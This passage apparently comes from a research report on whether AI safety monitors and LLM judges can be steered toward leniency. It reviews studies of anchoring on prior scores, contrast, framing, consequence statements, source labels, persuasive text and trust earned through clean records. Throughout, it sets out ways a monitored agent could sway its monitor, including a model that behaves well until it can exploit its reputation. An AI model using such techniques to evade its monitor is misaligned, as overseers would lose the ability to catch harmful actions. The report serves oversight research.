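This is closer to oversight than the essay scores are, because each message has a right answer and the judge missed it more often. All 219 of these messages were drifting or prohibited, so many of the planted labels were milder than the truth, which would help a monitored model. But some drifting messages were labeled "prohibited", and the published figures combine the labels that were too mild with those that were too severe, so they don't give a miss rate.

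### One jump or a steady pull

The steering argument needs evidence that a judge will carry forward a generous score, and the 20-text experiment doesn't provide it. Every prior score was below the acceptance mark, because in the loop that Kapetanovic and colleagues had in mind, accepted work never comes back. A low score made the judge stricter, so anchoring would hurt an agent that resubmits rejected work.

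In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had three models grade 98 health research papers from 1 to 4 and supplied each possible grade in turn. The final grade matched the supplied one in 31.9% of cases. Outright copying was therefore rare, since a model that ignored the supplied grade would still match it 25% of the time, when the supplied grade was the one it would have given anyway. The correlation between supplied and final grades was 0.32.

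When given the correct grade, the judges corrected 31 of 68 grades that had been too low and 38 of 82 that had been too high, or 46% in each direction. A high anchor therefore seems able to pull a judge up about as easily as a low one pulls it down. Accuracy also improved, from 64% to 84% for the largest model, so anchoring on a good score is helpful. The written reviews changed along with the grades, which is more worrying for oversight. When a grade went up, the review tended to mention more strengths and fewer weaknesses. If monitors do the same, a human who reads a monitor's explanation will find reasons that fit the shifted verdict.

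Another problem is that the shift may depend little on the earlier score. In their clearest test, Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score one piece of creative writing with prior scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9. The average was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it included a prior score. They also measured how likely each digit was to begin the model's score. With the plain prompt, the digit was "5" with 93% probability. With any of the four prior scores, it was "4" with a probability of almost exactly 1.

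That looks more like a single jump than a gradual pull. If the presence of a low earlier score triggers a fixed penalty, further low scores won't increase it. The same is presumably true of generous scores, though nobody has checked. The prompt with the earlier score also included an attempt number, so the score alone may not have caused the jump.

The evidence for a jump is weaker than it first appears, however. The leading digit stays the same when a score moves from 4.2 to 4.6. And on the one summary that the researchers used to test remedies, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score. If that trend continued, a prior score of about 4.1 would have had no effect, which is close to the 4.2 that the model gave by itself. A true pull toward the earlier value would produce this pattern. But the trend comes from one text, and 4.1 is above the highest prior score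 tested. A pull of 0.27 is also far too weak to keep adding up. The total effect of a repeated push would level off at about a third more than the effect of a single push.

### Warning the judge

Two obvious remedies are to tell the judge to disregard the earlier score and to make it reason through the rubric before it answers. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried both with GPT-4.1, on the one summary and on the compliance data. In the table, each pair of percentages gives the result without the prior label, then with it.

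| | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Warning to disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: change in score | −0.43 | −0.63 | −0.46 |
| Old errors corrected | 22% → 11% | 37% → 23% | 30% → 23% |
| Accuracy on messages the classifier got right | 76% → 68% | 68% → 63% | 74% → 74% |

Step-by-step reasoning increased the shift on the summary by about half, probably because the model reasoned toward the score it had seen. The evidence for this is that the pull per point of prior score nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.51. On the compliance data, step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4.1 fix old errors but also lowered its accuracy on messages the classifier had got right, with or without a planted label.

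The warning worked better, at least on the messages, where it removed the average loss of accuracy and only 7 of 163 correct verdicts flipped to the planted label. On the summary, the overall drop remained, but it no longer depended on the size of the prior score. The warning also raised the model's score from 4.25 to 4.50 when there was no earlier score to disregard, so an operator who adds such a sentence to a monitor's prompt may unintentionally change the monitor's standard. Leaving the old score out of the prompt avoids the problem altogether, where the job allows it.

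### When an acceptance makes the next one less likely

Contrast appears when a judge works through a list. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) gave three models the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Each batch put all 30 in one context in a new random order, and the model accepted or rejected them one by one, for a total of 6,000 verdicts per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that immediately followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that immediately followed an acceptance.

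Part of that gap needs no memory at all. Each batch contains every proposal once, so after a good one has gone by, the rest are slightly worse on average. With 30 proposals, this could explain at most three and a half of the 6.4 points. To separate the causes, Li and Ding fitted a statistical model of each verdict:

log-odds of acceptance = quality of the proposal + effect of the last few verdicts + effect of coming first + leniency of the batch

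Log-odds express probabilities on a scale where influences can be added together. Zero means 50%, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. The term for past verdicts (a lagged effect) is negative if an acceptance makes the next acceptance less likely. The term for the batch (a random intercept) is the same for all 30 verdicts in a batch and varies randomly between batches. On 100 new batches, the statistical model's 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 observed frequencies with which one verdict followed another, about as many as expected.

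All three judges were less likely to accept a proposal if they had accepted the previous one. The effect was strong in Claude Haiku 4.5, where each of the last three verdicts affected the next. According to the fitted values, a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance after three rejections would have a 26% chance if the last verdict had been an acceptance, and a 15% chance if all three had been.

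So a run of acceptances made these judges stricter, the opposite of a gradual slide into leniency. The effect is also limited, because if only the last three verdicts influence a judge, a fourth acceptance in a row doesn't make it any stricter. An agent could exploit contrast by proposing something outrageous just before something merely bad, but the advantage would last only about one verdict.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, in which a small judge accepted far more after seeing examples that were mostly acceptances. Perhaps a judge treats worked examples as a guide to how to decide, but compares the proposals in a list with one another and limits how many it approves. If so, the same log of past verdicts could make a monitor more or less accepting, depending on how the software presents it.

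### Lenient batches and strict batches

The batch term was large. Its variance was 0.446 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.418 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.173 for GPT-5.4-mini. For GPT-5.4-mini, that is a standard deviation of about 1.08 on the log-odds scale. If GPT-5.4-mini has a 50% chance of accepting a proposal in an average batch, it would accept the same proposal about 75% of the time in a batch one standard deviation more lenient, and about 25% of the time in a batch one standard deviation stricter. For the other two judges, the range is roughly 34% to 66%.

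The proposals in these batches were identical and their order was random, so nothing in the material favored leniency in one batch over another. Each batch also began with a clean context, so a lenient batch couldn't make the next one lenient. Steering would shift judgments in a particular direction and be caused by the monitored model's output, and neither is true of this variation. But the variation makes steering harder to spot, because two sessions will often differ by this much even when the underlying standard hasn't changed.

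The verdicts probably vary because a few arbitrary early ones influence the rest. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) hints at this with an experiment in which 30 separate runs of a model rated how happy or unhappy various gains and losses of money would make it. The ratings followed very different patterns across runs when each run could see its own earlier ratings, but only a few shared patterns when each run rated all the amounts in one prompt. These were ratings of feelings, though, and it is a guess that judging works in the same way.

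### Answers a model can see it gave

Choice-supportive bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to stick with one's own earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues measured it in Gemma 3 12B by asking the model which of two latitudes was a given city's, showing it advice from a second, fictitious model, and letting it answer again. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when that answer was hidden. When the first answer was visible and the second prompt contained no advice, it never changed its answer.

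The model wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. When the researchers replaced its answer to an easy question (which of two numbers is even) with the wrong one, it abandoned that answer in 74.5% of trials. The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. The model then changed its answer in 33.2% of trials with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

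A monitor judges the same question twice when an agent retries an action. Sticking with its earlier verdict, right or wrong, keeps its existing standard in place. This bias may matter more when something else pushes the standard in a particular direction. The same model also overreacted to advice that contradicted it, moving about two and a half times as far as an ideal reasoner would when its own answer was hidden, and twice as far when it was visible. An agent gives a monitor this kind of advice when it argues against a refusal.

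### When bad cases become rare

The monitor of a well-behaved agent will see few bad cases. In people, that alone can change how they judge. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students a long series of dots between purple and blue and asked which were blue. When blue dots became rare, the students widened the category and began to call purple dots blue.

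They found the same with threatening faces and with ethics. In the ethics study, 84 students acted as a review board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half of them, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. In the dot studies, the effect persisted despite a warning that blue dots would become rarer, an instruction to stay consistent, and a cash bonus for the most consistent participants.

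If monitors behaved like this, an agent's good behavior would make them stricter, so a clean record wouldn't lead to leniency. The reverse effect should worry operators more. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, students called fewer dots blue. By analogy, an agent that constantly bent the rules in small ways might narrow what its monitor counts as a violation.

Even in people, judgments don't always shift in the same direction. Experiments on searching for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, usually find that people miss more of them as they become rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast this low-prevalence effect with the opposite shift with the dots. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that attributes the difference largely to feedback. People who never learn whether they were right tend to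 widen the category, at least in simple sorting tasks. People who get feedback repeatedly see "nothing there" confirmed and come to demand more evidence (a higher c). In more realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, removing feedback stopped people from becoming more lenient but didn't reliably make them widen the category. A monitor also gets a kind of feedback when its notes record that its past alarms were false.

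Nobody appears to have run Levari's experiment on a language model, with the share of bad cases falling partway through a session. Temkit (2026) ran the nearest test in *AMEL*, asking 12 models yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each question came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier ones with their answers. Some of these histories had 90% "yes" answers and others had 90% "no". Temkit built them from clearly good and clearly bad items, so a mostly "yes" history is in effect a stretch in which bad cases are rare.

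After such a history, the models became about 5 percentage points more likely to say "yes", whereas prevalence-induced concept change would have made them less likely to. (Temkit also cites work by Chen and colleagues showing the opposite effect, in which models that had judged high-quality documents judged the next ones more strictly.) The results for mostly "no" histories are harder to interpret. Temkit describes an 11-point shift toward "no", but applying the paper's own formula to the published number gives a shift toward "yes". In a follow-up with two small models, both kinds of history raised the probability of "yes". If the formula is right, any history made these judges more lenient, whatever verdicts it contained.

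Code review was the most affected of the three subjects here but the least affected in the anchoring experiment. "Production-ready" is a vague standard, and human raters also disagreed most about the code, so context may have had more room to influence the answers. In all three subjects, the models' answers shifted about twice as much on items where they had already varied from run to run. For a monitor, those items would be the borderline actions.

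The shift after 50 earlier questions was no larger than after five, which suggests that adding more of the same history has little effect after the first few verdicts. Temkit didn't test histories shorter than five questions, so the shift could have appeared all at once or built up over the first few answers. Because the histories were scripted, the model's own lenient verdicts couldn't influence its later ones, which leaves open whether a monitor's errors would compound.

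## How framing changes a verdict

The description of a case may be enough to shift a monitor's judgment, even when the monitor's context contains no earlier cases or verdicts. Framing changes how conduct is described without changing the conduct itself. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, most people preferred a program certain to save 200 of 600 patients to a gamble with the same average result. When the same certain outcome was described as 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble.

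Language models can be very sensitive to framing. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models faced two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. They chose the same option 4.3% of the time in the first version and 68.8% of the time in the second. But the models were making their own choices rather than judging someone else's conduct.

Researchers often use "framing" more loosely than this report does. According to *Framing Matters* (2026), work on language models tends to confuse framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts. For example, a question in *FramingQA* (2026) may presuppose a wrong answer, which adds a false claim and so doesn't count as framing here.

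### When a stated purpose is more than a frame

Suppose a coding agent overwrites a settings file. "Tidied up the settings" and "overwrote the settings" describe the same act, so a monitor should treat them alike. But "overwrote the settings after saving a copy" adds a fact the monitor should consider.

Purpose is harder to classify because its relevance depends on the rule. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) treats a safety verdict as depending jointly on a request's text, intent and context, including authorization. In its example, one person analyzes a malicious program during an authorized response to an attack, and another adapts the program for unauthorized use. Their requests may share most of their vocabulary and still require opposite verdicts. Similarly, *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on sets of prompts that vary only the intent behind the same task, on the view that a model's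 help should depend on intent.

Other rules don't depend on the user's purpose. As *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) points out, the operator of a consumer chatbot may only want to keep harmful content from reaching users, whatever their intent. Under that rule, a sentence about the user's good intentions is only framing and shouldn't change the verdict.

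A workable test is that added words are framing if the correct verdict under the rule would stay the same even if they were true. Otherwise they are evidence, which may be false, and the next section covers their effect as persuasion.

Judges don't reliably make this distinction themselves. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had four models judge the same texts under three separate rules, which covered offensive wording, the writer's harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. When the intent and instructions rules called for different verdicts on a text, the models often gave the same verdict under both. They also flagged joking or quoted bad language under the wording rule, which was meant to exempt it. On a set of real conversations with chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 16% of the texts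 that broke the intent rule, while GPT-5.2 caught 73%.

Some of these apparent errors may come from wrong labels. To produce the labels used as correct answers, another model, GPT-4.1, scored features of each text, and fixed formulas converted the scores. On one of the datasets, these labels agreed with existing human labels between 70% and 86% of the time. Still, the results suggest that a stated purpose could sway a monitor even when its rule makes purpose irrelevant, and that a monitor might miss a bad purpose when the verdict should depend on it.

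### Telling a judge what depends on its verdict

An operator might mention in a monitor's instructions what its verdicts are for. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether that alone changes the verdicts. They assembled 1,520 responses, with equal numbers of safe answers, subtly harmful answers, blatantly harmful answers and refusals. The prompts came from the benchmarks HarmBench and WildGuard, which contain attempts to get harmful help from chatbots, and MT-Bench, which contains ordinary questions.

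Three judges labeled every response safe or unsafe under four system prompts (the standing instructions at the top of a model's context). The first prompt contained only a generic line about being a helpful assistant. Each of the others added one statement, either that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The table shows the share of subtly harmful HarmBench responses that each judge flagged as unsafe.

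| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Wider deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The deployment sentence produced the largest fall in the table, 9.8 points, although Gupta and colleagues had expected it to make judges stricter. They reasoned that a lenient verdict could now put an unsafe model in front of millions of people.

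The effect was weaker elsewhere. On the subtly harmful WildGuard responses, DeepSeek-V3 became more lenient under all three sentences, but Qwen2.5-72B stayed the same or became slightly stricter. On MT-Bench, the judges rated most refusals unsafe even without a consequence sentence, so "unsafe" there probably meant something closer to "unhelpful". Gupta and colleagues report an average fall across HarmBench and WildGuard of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the sentence, but averaging their detailed results gives smaller falls of 0.3 to 2.6 points.

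Where the effect appeared, it was mostly a change in the judges' standard. With the safe HarmBench responses counted as harmless and the subtly harmful ones as bad, the retraining sentence left d′ almost unchanged for all three judges (the largest drop was from about 0.8 to 0.7) but raised c by between 0.13 and 0.22. In the example monitor from the signal-detection table, a rise of 0.17 in c would lower the catch rate from 69% to 63%.

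The consequences may not have caused this. The experiment did not test a neutral added sentence, so the judges may have been reacting to the longer prompt or to the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", which introduced all three consequences. A threat and a promise had similar effects, which fits either explanation.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. A keyword search of that reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments. Gupta and colleagues conclude that inspecting a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. But the search may not have worked as intended, because its terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which should turn up by chance somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful requests.

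### Labels for source and date

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair they added invented labels, such as dates of 2025 for the first text and 1950 for the second. Then they swapped the labels and asked again.

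GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when that answer had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. For stories, GPT-4o's shift was 16 points and Gemini's was 4. Both judges also preferred texts labeled as human to those labeled as a language model's, and preferred either to texts labeled as from an unknown source. GPT-4o, the only judge tested with an "expert" label, chose the first factual answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled "expert" and the other "unknown source", and 44% when the labels were reversed.

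Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its explanations. Both justified their choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness, so a person reading the explanations would have seen no sign that the labels influenced the verdicts.

Some of this influence is arguably reasonable. A scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, so a judge that is unsure of the science has a reason to prefer the newer one. That reason is much weaker for short stories, where the effect can also be large. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with six judges and found that the date labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points.

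In this follow-up, most judges again rarely or never mentioned the dates. The exceptions were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, which mentioned them in 46% and 57% of their explanations for factual answers. Their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the date didn't remove its effect. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity made little difference, which suggests that the judges weren't reacting to just any label.

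Most of these judges are old, but newer ones also respond to labels. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rate selections of story ideas from 1 to 7. The average rating was about 4.9 when the prompt called a selection "your own" and 4.5 when it attributed the selection to "another language model". It made no difference who had really chosen the ideas. An operator who tells a monitor which model it is watching may unintentionally add such a label.

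### The same rule in other words

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether judges resist framing in their instructions and whether they still follow those instructions. They tested both because a judge that ignored its instructions entirely would be immune to framing in them but useless. The judges read records of agents' actions and decided whether each agent had broken a written safety policy. The researchers kept the records fixed and changed only the policy.

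One of the changes, switching between a strict and a lenient policy, justified a different verdict. The strict policy treated doubtful cases as unsafe and, for example, forbade sharing user data with any recipient the user hadn't explicitly authorized. The lenient policy covered the same risks but required clear evidence of a violation or significant harm, and treated borderline cases as safe.

Other changes should have made no difference. The researchers restructured sentences, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree unanimously that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning, including its exceptions, its default verdict and the level of risk it tolerated. (They may have been generous. One sample rewrite replaces "verified authorization" with "confirmed consent", which a lawyer might not accept as equivalent.)

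The table's first column of figures shows how often judges contradicted themselves when the prompt was identical. The next three show how many more verdicts changed under each rewrite, in percentage points, and the last shows the share that changed when the lenient policy replaced the strict one.

| Judge | Identical prompt | Restructured | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
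| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | +3.5 | +1.1 | +6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | +1.2 | +0.6 | +9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | +10.4 | +5.8 | +6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

The lenient policy changed 516 verdicts across the five judges, 515 of them from unsafe to safe. Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the most fragile judge, the three rewrites had on average less than a quarter of the lenient policy's effect. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the test, changed its verdicts no more often under the rewrites than when it saw the same prompt twice. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that today's judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength".

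The smaller judges' failures are still troubling, because some occurred on clear cases. In one, an agent had republished public health material, and human annotators considered this safe under both strict and lenient standards. DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed in three identical runs. It also described the work as harmless after the researchers restructured the policy's sentences. But when they used synonyms or moved the exceptions, it judged the same conduct unsafe on the grounds that the agent hadn't verified its authorization to use the material.

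That error made the judge stricter, but steering requires errors that favor the monitored model. Some wording changes did shift verdicts in a consistent direction. Describing safe conduct before unsafe conduct moved three of the four smaller judges toward "safe", although Weng and colleagues acknowledge that this change can alter the rule in borderline cases. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and review dates, changed 43 verdicts, 35 of them from safe to unsafe. This is weak evidence that extra text doesn't make judges lenient in general, which bears on the missing control in the consequence experiment, but that experiment used different judges and material.

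### From one prompt to a lasting shift

These experiments support premise 3, that material in a monitor's context can change its verdicts on unchanged conduct. They support the rest of the argument much less. Each effect came from a single prompt and would disappear in a fresh-context judge as soon as the frame was removed. The experimenters also wrote the varying text themselves and put it in the instructions, the labels or the policy, which an operator normally controls and a monitored model can't edit.

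A monitored model frames its own actions when it describes them. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that the style of an agent's written reasoning could by itself make judges more likely to accept failed work as successful. If such descriptions stay in a monitor's running context or notes, their framing can also affect its verdicts on later cases.

Even if a frame's effect lasts, it may not grow, and none of these experiments repeated a frame to test whether the effects add up.

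The most dangerous way to shift a judge's verdicts appears to be changing the rules it applies. The judge that Jwa and colleagues built rewrites its own guidelines after reading the answers it judges. In the policy test, softening "must not" to "should avoid" changed at most 6.1 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did, so an operator could easily overlook one such edit. A long series of edits, each seeming like a sensible clarification, might turn a strict policy into the lenient one that changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts. It is unknown whether a judge's guidelines would soften in this way, but an operator could check by comparing the current guidelines with the original text, which is much easier than detecting a small change in verdicts.

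## Persuasion, evidence and earned trust

An agent that wants to delete a folder might write that it has made a backup. If that is true, the monitor should be more lenient. Little (2023), an overview of formal models of persuasion, uses "persuasion" for any attempt by a sender to make a receiver's beliefs or behavior "more favorable". This includes both an honest report of a backup and a false one. The steering argument is only about cases where the monitor's suspicion falls further than the evidence justifies, so it requires an account of how far suspicion should fall.

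### How far a belief should move

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much an agent's statement should change a monitor's judgment. Suppose a monitor puts the chance that a deletion is harmful at 20%, and that agents mention a backup before 80% of harmless deletions and 30% of harmful ones. Out of 100 deletions, 70 will include a mention, and 6 of those will be harmful. The other 30 will not, and 14 of those will be harmful. A mention should therefore lower the monitor's suspicion to 6 in 70, or about 9%, and the absence of one should raise it to 14 in 30, or about 47%.

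The monitor ends up at 9% in 70 cases and at 47% in 30, which averages out to 20%, exactly where it started. This always happens:

expected posterior = prior

The prior is the monitor's belief before it sees the evidence, and the posterior is its belief afterwards. The expectation is an average over everything the monitor might read next, weighted by how likely each possibility is. If a monitor expected further reading to make it less suspicious on average, it would already have a reason to be less suspicious now. Mentioning a backup can therefore lower the monitor's suspicion only if not mentioning one raises it. If every agent mentions a backup before every deletion, the mention should have no effect.

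If a monitor's average belief drifts in a direction an observer can predict, something is wrong. The monitor may be giving the text more weight than it deserves, or it may have a wrong model of the source. For example, it might assume that agents rarely claim to have backups that don't exist, when this agent always does.

The rule constrains verdicts less than beliefs, though, so an agent that controls which evidence exists can influence even a monitor that reasons perfectly. Suppose 30% of an agent's requests are harmful and the monitor blocks any request it considers at least 20% likely to be harmful. Without further information, it blocks everything. Now suppose the agent's logs look clean for every harmless request and for 58% of the harmful ones. A clean log lowers the monitor's estimate to just under 20%, so it allows 87% of all requests, including more than half of the harmful ones.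 Its average estimate across all requests is still 30%, and it has made no mistake in its reasoning.

Language models are not perfect reasoners. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested several of them on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a research paper. A separate model rated the belief each model expressed at the start and end of its reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line:

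change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

If a model updates its beliefs correctly, both M and the constant are zero. M was positive across most of the models, subjects and prompts, so models that began by leaning one way tended to lean further that way after reasoning. Where the true answers were available, a higher M was associated with less accurate predictions. A monitor with this tendency would become more confident in its first impression of a borderline action just by reasoning about it for longer.

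However, M alone wouldn't show that a monitor had gradually become more lenient. If the monitor's suspicion fell by five points in every case, M would be zero and the constant would account for the entire drop.

### Trust earned by a clean record

Bayes' rule also says how much a clean record is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy agent misbehaves visibly in 10% of its sessions while a trustworthy one never does. An untrustworthy agent would then get through 20 sessions without visible misbehavior with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. After 20 clean sessions, the chance that the agent is untrustworthy is

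(0.1 × 0.12) / (0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.3%

About 91% of monitors in this position would see a clean record and become less suspicious. The other 9% would catch the agent misbehaving and become certain that it was untrustworthy, so average suspicion across all the monitors would stay at 10%. A monitor that gradually comes to trust one agent may therefore be reasoning correctly.

The effect on the monitor's standard could still be large. If harmful actions come only from untrustworthy agents, they are now about 7.5 times rarer than the monitor first assumed. In signal detection theory, the best cutoff then rises by ln(7.5)/d′, which is about 1 for the earlier example monitor with d′ = 2. If its original cutoff of c = 0.5 was right for the original odds, the cutoff should now rise to about 1.5, and the catch rate should fall from 69% to 31%. This change is as large as the runaway drift in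 the accumulation example, but here it is correct because harmful actions are much rarer.

But suppose an untrustworthy agent would also behave well early on. Twenty clean sessions are then equally likely from either kind of agent, so the monitor should keep its estimate that the agent is untrustworthy at 10%. If it lowers the estimate to 1.3% anyway, it is wrong about how an untrustworthy agent behaves, and it will miss most of the harmful actions when they come.

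Operators rarely know which of these assumptions is right. The table adds an intermediate case in which half of untrustworthy agents misbehave early and half wait.

| How untrustworthy agents behave | Suspicion after 20 clean sessions | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All misbehave visibly in 10% of sessions | 1.3% | under 0.001% |
| Half do so, half wait | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| All wait | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, the record soon stops being informative. By the twentieth session it has exposed most of the careless agents, and about nine in ten of the remaining untrustworthy agents are the patient kind, so eighty more clean sessions barely lower the suspicion.

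Earned trust is also relevant to premise 4, that changes add up over time. Under the first assumption, each clean session reduces the odds that the agent is untrustworthy by the same 10%, and none of that reduction fades, which corresponds to *a* = 1 in the accumulation model. A monitor that keeps a record of clean sessions can become steadily more lenient without any bias in how it reads text.

Sobel's (1985) economic model in *A Theory of Credibility* shows why an untrustworthy person might wait before betraying someone's trust. In the model, someone must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. That person benefits from building a reputation by being accurate and useful. This gives people in long-term arrangements a reason to stay reliable without a binding contract, but it also gives an enemy a reason to act like a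 friend until it is worthwhile to "cash in" on that reputation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hostile agent gains 1 unit from every session in which its monitor trusts it, and that each session has a 95% chance of leading to another. Its expected future gain is 0.95/0.05, or 19 units. A violation that ends the relationship is worthwhile only if it gains the agent at least 19 units, so the agent will behave well until it gets an opportunity that large. A monitor that has watched it handle hundreds of routine tasks has therefore learned very little about what it will do with the production database.

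An agent that remembers nothing between sessions and gains nothing from later ones wouldn't have this incentive. But the problem can arise without strategy. If an agent's faults appear only when it handles passwords, its record will be clean until someone gives it a password. Either way, trust earned on low-stakes work shouldn't carry over in full to high-stakes work.

### Judges that yield to argument

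These calculations assume a monitor that weighs evidence correctly, but several experiments suggest that language models also respond to text that isn't evidence.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had GPT-4o write flawed solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks. Judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive text that left the mathematics unchanged. The researchers tested 14 judges and seven categories of persuasion, and gave detailed results for Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. For each category, the last column averages the published changes over all 24 combinations of these four judges and six benchmarks, because the study's own averages include only the combinations in which the score rose.

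| Category | What the added text does | Combinations with a higher score | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Appeals to the judge's earlier verdicts | 22 of 24 | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks the judge to reward effort | 23 of 24 | +2.2% |
| Identity | Appeals to the judge's role or values | 20 of 24 | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims an expert's approval | 18 of 24 | +1.5% |
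| Flattery | Praises the judge | 16 of 24 | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 of 24 | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions hardship | 7 of 24 | −1.0% |

These effects are small. A 3.2% rise on a typical score of 3.5 is about a tenth of a point. Appeals to the majority and to pity lowered scores on average, and GPT-4o's scores fell by 0.7% overall. Claims of wide agreement lowered GPT-4o's scores by several percent, which is roughly how a sensible grader would respond. Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable. This is true for at least some categories of persuasion, but an agent that picked a category at random would not, on average, have raised its score from GPT-4o.

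But an agent wouldn't have to pick categories at random, and the categories reinforced each other. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, consistency alone raised scores by about 2.4% and identity alone by 1.5%, but the two together raised them by 7.8%. This was the best of the 21 possible pairs, so some of the excess is probably luck. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped with only some categories, and asking it to reason step by step tended to make the inflation worse, as it did with planted scores in the anchoring experiment.

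Consistency is the most interesting category for monitoring. The judges in this experiment had no earlier verdicts, so the appeals to them had no basis. A monitor that keeps its history has earlier verdicts that an agent could cite truthfully.

A monitored model can affect its monitor without addressing it. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that a model's written reasoning can sometimes lower a monitor's accuracy, though it barely affected a larger monitor.

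Much larger shifts appear over whole conversations. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them hold a discussion or read a long text, and then asked the same question again. The discussions covered moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, and another model argued for the opposite position for up to ten rounds. In the reading task, models read political works of up to 80,000 words and answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

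The researchers also tested behavior by giving models tasks in which the choice of tool or action implied a position, just as booking a vegan restaurant implies a view on veganism. The table shows how often the answer or the action changed.

| Model | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
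| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

When the other model supplied relevant facts, GPT-5 changed its answer 72.7% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet's actions changed more often than its answers in the debates, so asking a monitor whether its standard has changed may not reveal how it will act.

Changing one's mind after a debate can be rational. But the opponent always argued against the model's first answer, and a correct updater would expect such an opponent to find something to say whatever the truth was. If the opponent's case was weak, the updater should sometimes become more confident in its first answer. GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points toward its opponent on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. Such a large and predictable shift is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian benchmark, even allowing for some random variation in the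 first answers.

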